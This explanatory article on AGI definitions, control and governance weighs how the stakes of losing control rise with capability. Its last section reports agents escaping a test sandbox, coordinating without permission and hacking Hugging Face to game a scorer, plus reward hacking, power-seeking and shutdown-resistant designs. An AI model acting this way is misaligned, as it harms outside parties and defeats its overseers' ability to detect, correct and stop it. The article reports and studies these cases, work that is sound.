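# Control and governance of AGI-level systems: how the stakes grow with capability

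## What is an AGI-level system, and what does it mean to control one?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the whole range of mental work people do, rather than one job such as playing chess. An AGI-level system matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks and can act on its own. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Several large companies are trying to build such systems. Governing them means making sure people can direct and stop them, and deciding who may build, hold and use them.

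Experts disagree on whether AGI has already arrived, is a few years off or is decades away. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in how they define it.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Like nearly all modern AI, it is a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions written by a programmer, a neural network learns from examples.

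*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes how developers train a neural network. Aguirre, a physics professor, wrote the essay to argue against building AGI, but its account of training is standard. The training program gives the network a task, typically to predict the next fragment of a text, and scores the answer. It then calculates which small changes to the network's weights would improve the score, makes them, and moves on to another fragment. After an enormous number of rounds, the network predicts well. Developers then train it further with feedback that rewards helpful answers and good work on tasks.

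Developers don't program a model's abilities by hand, so they don't start with a full list of them. Predicting text from many fields takes many different skills, and OpenAI's GPT-4 acquired some that its developers did not plan or foresee. To find out what a finished model can do, developers have to run tests, called evaluations. Inspecting the model's weights is a poor substitute because researchers can only partly interpret them.

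Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Aguirre estimated that the leading models of early 2025 used roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds nonstop, they would need about a billion years to do that many. More compute reliably improves a model's scores on clearly defined measures, though better data or algorithms can achieve the same scores with less compute. Some laws use training compute to decide which models face stricter rules.

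All this work produces a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Whoever has a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

A language model on its own only produces output. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and add software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. The model uses each result to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. Aguirre points out that an agent needs to get each step right 97% of the time to complete a 20-step task about half the time. At 99%, it could complete a task of nearly 70 steps with the same odds, so a small gain in reliability makes much longer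 tasks possible.

### Three definitions of AGI

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates systems on both performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks it does that well. A general system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. It is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. Superintelligence outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. In September 2023, the paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging, and suggested that Competent best fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

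"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale from ability. This second scale describes the role people give a system, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the more independent roles possible but not necessary. An operator can keep a very able model as a consultant that works only when someone calls on it.

Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which only humans have had so far. A system that lacks one of the three may be powerful, but it is closer to a tool. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks without help, at or above the level of top experts, a standard no single person could meet. Aguirre uses "superintelligence" for systems that outperform even the combined expertise of humanity.

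Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "powerful AI" instead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use every channel open to a person working remotely, and it can work on a task alone for hours, days or weeks. His definition also includes the ability to run millions of copies on the hardware that trained the model, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this definition, a company with a smart enough model might still not have powerful AI if it lacked the chips to run the model at that scale.

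The DeepMind scale is the most useful of these for measuring progress because it is divided into levels. It is less useful for assessing control, which depends heavily on what a system is allowed to do unsupervised and how many copies are running. Aguirre and Amodei focus on those two factors.

### One model, different verdicts

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. AGI used to be a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Aguirre mentions leaked documents that reportedly defined it in that context as AI that generates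 $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI.

On the DeepMind scale, Astra could plausibly count as Competent AGI, which requires only matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It could do so and still fail Aguirre's test for full AGI, because one lasting weakness, for instance in learning new skills, would be enough to disqualify it. Amodei's definition would also depend on how many copies of Astra OpenAI could run, and how fast.

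Even the lenient verdict is hard to confirm, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong in the test and what share of them a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to fill that gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. The sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education, an easier comparison than the skilled adults of the 2023 scale. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own thinking), so a claim that a model has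 or has not reached AGI still rests partly on judgement.

### Where systems stand in December 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On November 11, 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A week later it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. The index ranks models well, but no score on it is defined as AGI, and it covers only abilities that have benchmarks.

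Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Amodei writes that some of the strongest engineers he has ever met now hand almost all their coding to AI. His essay described models as beginning to make progress on unsolved problems in mathematics. Since then, an Anthropic model has settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December 2026.

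Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected it within two to three years as of October 2026, down from three to five earlier in the year. Hassabis has proposed a demanding test, in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would have to derive general relativity. The news site Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, gave a much later date in its June 2026 survey, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026).

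| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
| LEAP panel | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 (median answer) |

The LEAP panel's question was more demanding, because it set a limit on cost as well as a high standard of skill, and that probably explains some of the gap. Forecasters' recent record favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and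 what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast slipped by the same proportion, two to three years would become two to nine. This adjustment is crude, and 18 months is a short record for judging a forecast for 2050.

### Control, misuse and loss of control

People have control of an AI system when they can direct it, correct it and stop it. They lose control when the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Control differs from alignment, which is the effort to make a system do what people want. Good alignment makes it less likely that people will need to correct or stop a system, but they must still be able to do so if alignment fails.

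Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, distinguish it from loss of control, where the threat is the system itself rather than a person using it as a tool. Amodei makes a similar distinction with the imagined country of geniuses, which might have hostile aims of its own or might follow every instruction, in which case the danger comes from a terrorist or dictator giving the orders. The remedies also differ, since an off switch doesn't protect against an operator who wants the harm to happen.

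Official definitions of loss of control vary widely. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also covers a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would include a chatbot that strays from its assigned task. Bollinger and colleagues object that a chatbot bypassing a guardrail and a superintelligent agent resisting shutdown are different problems that need different responses.

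It is more useful to think of loss of control in degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Its mildest category, "Deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. Bollinger and colleagues recount an incident that seems to belong here. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

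That leaves a gap near the top, because people could permanently lose control and still survive. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their analysis because they considered it too uncertain. Bollinger and colleagues allow for it, citing an argument by Kulveit and others that human influence could gradually decline as AI takes over more of the work of running society. No single system would need to rebel, and there might be no obvious moment to intervene.

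The stakes of a control failure depend on how much harm it could do, how likely it is, and how far people could undo it. Stix and colleagues address harm and reversibility but do not estimate likelihood, which is the hardest of the three to establish.

### Where rules can act

Governments and companies can act while a company is developing a model, while its staff use the model internally, and when the company releases it.

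During development, rules can cover how much compute a company uses, how it secures the weights and which evaluations it runs. Large training runs need specialised chips that only a handful of companies make, and Aguirre sees this as a practical way to enforce rules.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often begins before the public has heard of the model. The system that settled the invariant subspace problem was internal. Companies also use their models to build better models. Amodei writes that AI already speeds up Anthropic's work on its next systems considerably, and that a generation able to build its successor autonomously may be only one or two years away. This process, in which AI does more and more of the work of building new AI, is called recursive self-improvement. A rule that applies only on release would not cover this internal work. Stix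 and colleagues list AI research and development among the high-stakes settings for AI, alongside critical infrastructure and the military. They recommend giving a system only the tools and permissions its task requires, which a company can do without making the model less capable.

Release is the most visible point of control, but the checks there can still be weak. OpenAI took part in a US government review before launching Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the review is voluntary and does not amount to clearance, and that Europe has no pre-release check. After release, a company can still restrict or switch off a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

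## Why would losing control cost more as AI becomes more capable?

Losing control of a more capable AI system would do more harm, even though such a system usually makes fewer mistakes on any one task, because people give it more tasks, more important tasks and more freedom. When it does fail, the damage is harder to notice and repair. It may also help build an even more capable system. Some parts of this argument have much better support than others.

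### How ability raises the stakes

Better technology lets an action have wider effects. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, calls technology an amplifier of intentions. A chess program can do little harm because it can only play chess. A model that can write software, understand biology and hold a conversation could do harm with any of those skills, or combine them to do something that none would allow alone.

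People also leave a system alone for longer once it stops getting stuck, so an early mistake can spoil more work before anyone sees it. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists and prominent sceptics about superintelligence, examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" behind the project was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the agents' logs. The group still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

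Each new human expert needs years of training. Operators can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power it needs, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The copies also work fast. At ten times human speed, an agent that goes wrong at 6 p.m. on Friday has done almost 26 days of nonstop human work by 8 a.m. on Monday. And because the copies have the same weights, they have the same flaws, so a hundred thousand of them could all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas that many employees would make different ones.

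Competition pushes companies to hand more work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to those that don't. They also expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems about to take over, and employers to stop paying for the training. To take the work back, companies would then have to find people who still know how to do it. Kulveit and colleagues argue this from incentives and do not measure how fast skills are disappearing.

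Overseers have more trouble judging work that is beyond their own ability, and testers can misjudge even simple software. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives an example. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness. Amodei describes a further difficulty with frontier models, which can behave differently in different circumstances, so a fault that forms in training may not appear in a test.

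A system with more skills and wider permissions has more ways to cause permanent harm. Engineers can restore a deleted database from a backup, but they can't reverse a death or recall a stolen copy of a model's weights.

All of this applies even if the system has no aims of its own, but a system might also actively resist its operators. According to a long-standing argument, it would, because power helps with almost any goal, so training on many different goals would teach a system to seek power. Amodei thinks this argument about incentives is too loose to count as proof. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, rather than a single goal that they pursue above everything else. Amodei's own concern is that training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that a more capable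 model could do more damage with it. This concern is easier to defend because it assumes only that training sometimes goes wrong, which developers have already seen.

### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula shows how these effects combine:

expected yearly harm = n × p × q × D

Here n is the number of tasks people delegate to a system in a year, and p is the chance that any one task ends in a serious failure. q is the chance that nobody catches the failure in time, and D is the harm an uncaught failure does. The figures below are invented for illustration.

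| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year (n) | 1 million | 100 million |
| Chance of serious failure per task (p) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that nobody catches it in time (q) | 10% | 50% |
| Harm if nobody does (D) | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly harm | $100,000 | $5 billion |

System B is ten times more reliable than System A on each task, but its expected harm is 50,000 times greater. To reduce that harm to System A's level through reliability alone, System B's developers would have to cut serious failures to one in 500 billion tasks.

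Nobody has measured all four quantities for a real frontier model, so the example can't show that the stakes are rising. For the stakes to rise, the number of tasks, the chance of missing a failure and the harm per failure must together grow faster than the failure rate falls. People choose how many tasks to delegate and how much damage a system could do, so better technology does not raise the stakes by itself.

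Most of the effects do not depend on generality:

| What changes | Does it need a general system? | Terms it raises |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of harm | Yes, although skill in one critical field can do great harm | D |
| Longer runs between checks | No | q, D |
| Copying and speed | No | n, q |
| Delegation and lost skills | Only if the loss is to spread across most occupations | n, q |
| Errors that overseers miss | No | q |
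| Permanent losses | No | D |
| Help in building a successor | Skill in AI research may be enough | Potentially all four |

Chess programs have no general intelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that a human paired with one can hardly do better than defer to it. Automated trading is just as narrow, and it probably played a part in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, after which regulators introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading. A reader in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), imagined a worse case, in which a trading system arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions, giving its operators a strong reason to leave it running.

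### Why averages mislead when a loss is permanent

Expected harm is an average, which works well for losses that are frequent, separate and small enough for society to absorb, such as car accidents. Suppose one AI system causes five $1 billion accidents every year, and another has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. Both have an expected yearly harm of $5 billion. Insurers could price the five accidents, and engineers could learn from each one. The second system would probably look harmless for decades and then cause a loss that no insurer could pay. Copies of an AI system that share a flaw can all fail together, which makes such rare, enormous losses more likely.

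If the loss is permanent, people also can't make up for it later. A 1% yearly chance of permanent catastrophe adds up to a chance of about 40% over 50 years, so looking only at the average for a single year understates the long-term risk.

Nobody knows whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1%, a thousandth of that or zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of this risk have no solid basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the danger to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the question.

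The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify ignoring it. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The 2025 paper points out that skilled forecasters also disagree about the likelihood of nuclear war, in one case by a factor of ten, yet governments prepare for it. In early March 2020, some observers dismissed a Covid pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China as inside it.

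The reply is right about uncertainty, but it doesn't provide the missing number. Without that number, minor precautions are much easier to justify than drastic ones. A company loses little by keeping an agent away from a power grid, whereas halting AI development would require far stronger evidence.

### How AI could help build its successor

The oldest part of the argument concerns recursive self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

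The process could begin well before a machine surpasses everyone. AI researchers think of a change to a model or its training, write the code, run an experiment and keep what works. A model that does some of this work shortens the cycle, which produces a better model that can do more of the work, and so on. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself.

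Bostrom turned the question into a formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"):

dI/dt = O / R

If people supply a constant effort O and the difficulty R doesn't change, intelligence I rises linearly. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system begins to supply most of the effort. From then on O grows with I, and if R stays the same, growth becomes exponential. But improvements may get harder to find, which would raise R. If R rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel out and growth is linear again. If R rises faster, progress slows. The formula can therefore produce an explosion or a plateau, depending on how R changes, which nobody knows how to measure in advance.

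*Superintelligence 6* reports that Bostrom judged a fast or medium-speed takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. It questions his argument, as did several readers. One asked why a human-level AI would suddenly gain a great deal by reading the whole internet, when its developers would surely have had it read most of the internet already. This objection has held up, because developers trained language models on vast amounts of text long before the models could match skilled people, so that particular source of sudden gains was no longer available. Another reader pointed out that a project can attract more and more effort without ever doing most of its own improvement.

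Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They think the main limits on powerful AI lie outside the system, such as the need to learn from the real world, and that a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Even if a model invented a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors would still need years to test it on patients. The objection is weaker for AI research itself, where many experiments run entirely on computers, although these still take time and scarce chips. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if recursive self-improvement does happen, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

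Control depends on how much time people have between one generation of models and the next. Rapid self-improvement would give them less time to test each model before it helped build another. A flaw that testers missed could affect the successor's training, and the successor would be harder to check.

### Do the stakes rise smoothly or jump?

Both sides of this debate expect capabilities to rise without a sudden break. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a gradual increase in AI's share of AI research. The AI Futures Project expects the rise in capabilities to become extremely steep, though still continuous. The two sides disagree about how fast capabilities will rise compared with how quickly companies and governments can react.

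The stakes can jump even while capabilities rise smoothly. When an operator connects a model to a payment system or a power grid, the harm it could do rises sharply, though the model hasn't changed. A small gain in reliability can have a similar effect, because it lets an agent finish much longer tasks, and a company may hand over a whole job once an agent can complete it.

Harm can also build up unseen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many small disruptions weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. Yearly damage figures would give little warning, because they would show only small disruptions before the catastrophe.

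### Losing control gradually

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of control that needs no hostile system, whereas most accounts centre on a single event in which a system escapes its restraints and its operators fail to stop it. The argument starts from the claim that economies and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have a reason to care what people want, even between elections. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for human work has made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century.

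If AI came to do most work better and more cheaply, that reason would weaken. Workers would earn less and have less to spend as consumers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would depend less on its citizens' support. People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies that profited from AI would have more and more money to spend on influencing politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect a loss of influence in one part of society to spread to the others.

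In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable, perhaps on income from shares or state payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. The economy might look healthy throughout. In the severe version, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford the necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. An off switch would offer little protection to a country whose hospitals, banks and food supply depended on AI, because using it would disrupt them all.

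According to this argument, people could lose control without any single system disobeying. If it is right, making each AI follow its owner's instructions would not be enough, because those instructions would be part of the problem. The paper also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of control.

The forecast depends on AI replacing people across nearly all kinds of work, and there is little sign of that so far. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in 2026 that employment and wages were still rising in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable, such as radiology. The human share of income stayed stable through electrification and the spread of computers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, while AI could compete for the complex ones too. Their argument is a good reason not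 to rely on the historical pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern will break.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. But mass unemployment could cause a slump that reduces investment in AI, or bring to power a government that restricts AI. The process could finish only if it moved slowly enough to avoid a backlash, or took away people's means of resisting before they saw the need to resist. Either is possible but not certain.

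### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed case against the view that greater capability brings much greater danger. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, and compare its importance to that of electricity. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A highly capable system with no access to money, machines or networks can do very little. Advocates of the superintelligence view expect very capable systems to gain power whatever people do, so they focus on making those systems well-behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

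Suppose better monitoring cut the share of System B's failures that go uncaught from 50% to 0.5%. By the formula for expected harm, its expected yearly harm would fall from $5 billion to $50 million, still 500 times that of System A. If its operators also limited its permissions so that no failure could cost more than $1 million, expected harm would fall to $50,000, half that of System A. System B would then be safer than System A, despite being much more capable and doing a hundred times as much work.

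Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They studied about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

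The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But these figures measure how many people use AI, not how much authority they give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision and can still work without it. Programming is better evidence of delegation, since some leading engineers now give AI almost all their coding. Adoption in that field took years rather than decades.

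A stronger reply is that slow adoption by hospitals would not delay an AI company that was using its own models to build better ones. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face few rules on using it internally and can put a new model to work at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about outside limits answers part of this objection. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, where some of the worst failures could happen.

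Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about how competition affects safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless companies to lose out, and cite self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put the cautious at a disadvantage. Which view is right probably depends on whether a failure harms the company that caused it. A crash quickly damages the carmaker, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies had weaker incentives, because it is hard to prove that their products caused a particular harm. An AI failure that spread across society, or came years later, would be more like the harms of social media.

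Finally, the two sides disagree about whether people can control a system much more capable than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI should be compared with people who use AI. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit of what is possible, just as the fastest sprinter's speed is not the fastest anything can move. It expects monitoring and restricted permissions to work while AI is close to human ability and to fail later. The sprinter comparison doesn't prove that AI will get far beyond human teams. But chess shows that a person working with an AI can become unnecessary, and an overseer in that position can't contribute much to safety.

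*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree less than their titles suggest. In November 2025, the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI systems able to do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if they arrived within a decade. They also considered alignment unsolved, opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

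The statement also predicted that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. The "normal technology" view depends mainly on such predictions about how quickly society changes, and much less on how quickly models improve.

### Better defences and lost benefits

AI also strengthens defences, which could keep the stakes from rising. Security teams can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that a capability should worry people only if it helps attackers more than defenders, and that restricting AI could leave defenders worse off. But in a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. An attacker needs only one open flaw, and can exploit it while a hospital is still finding, testing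 and installing the repair. Defensive AI may also be less useful against a failure of AI itself if the monitoring system shares the flaws of the system it monitors.

The formula for expected harm leaves out benefits. If each of System B's 100 million tasks were worth $100, the system would produce $10 billion of value a year, twice its expected harm. Banning it would make society poorer on average. RAND, an American policy research organisation, similarly argues that when countries compete, the value of AI depends on how much of its benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that manages those risks well may gain more than one that simply moves fastest.

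Weighing benefits against harms in this way works best when the harms can be repaired and the people who benefit can compensate those who suffer. It works badly for a loss that nobody could survive or reverse, which is the main argument for treating such risks separately. But delaying AI can also do permanent harm, because patients may die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped researchers find sooner.

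## What do incidents and tests show so far?

By December 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies' computer systems during tests, and in the worst case the developer took days to notice. These failures have done little damage so far. Tests also show that models are improving quickly, though the newest models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. There is now good evidence that people can temporarily lose control of a capable system, but much less evidence about how bad the consequences could be.

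### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told them to attack software inside the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use only.

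The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days. These figures come from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Early accounts had suggested that one or two agents were responsible. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

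OpenAI missed several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent sending unauthorised messages and using the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after agents cause an outage; tests later resume |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
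| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |

The leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before acting, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It reached that conclusion afterward, when it knew what to look for.

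The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Judged by damage alone, the attack belongs near the mild end of the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the tests, and it began to do so on the day of the alert. Its main failure was in detection, the term q in the formula for expected harm.

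METR and Redwood found that the agents already had answers to their tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to pass those answers off to an automated scorer as honestly earned, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether answers were honestly earned, so the attack gained the agents nothing. Developers call this "reward hacking", when a model earns its reward in a way they did not intend. The agents had very large budgets for reasoning, and they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible.

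This fits Amodei's modest claim that training sometimes produces destructive behaviour. It also gives some support to the older theory of power-seeking, because OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and information for the group.

The test is a poor guide to ordinary use because OpenAI had set the models to hack and had left off many of the safeguards that protect its public products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but a failure 100 times rarer will happen just as often if there are 100 times as many runs. The outside investigators looked only at July 7 to 13, and Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the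 agents.

Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew who was behind it, and later published evidence from its own systems, so publicity can't explain the attack itself. It may have shaped how OpenAI described the attack. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that OpenAI's disclosure was "very obviously a PR announcement first".

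OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and moved staff to security and alignment work. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when it trains or tests tool-using models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also took part in the attack. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, and the company released GPT-6 Astra eight days later.

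### Similar incidents at Anthropic

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had also gained access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

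A useful failure rate would measure how often models attacked when they had the chance. Dividing the four cases by all 481 million transcripts gives about one in 120 million, but the total doesn't show how many transcripts gave a model that chance. A model can attack a stranger's website only if it has internet access, and it is unlikely to try unless something in its task suggests doing so.

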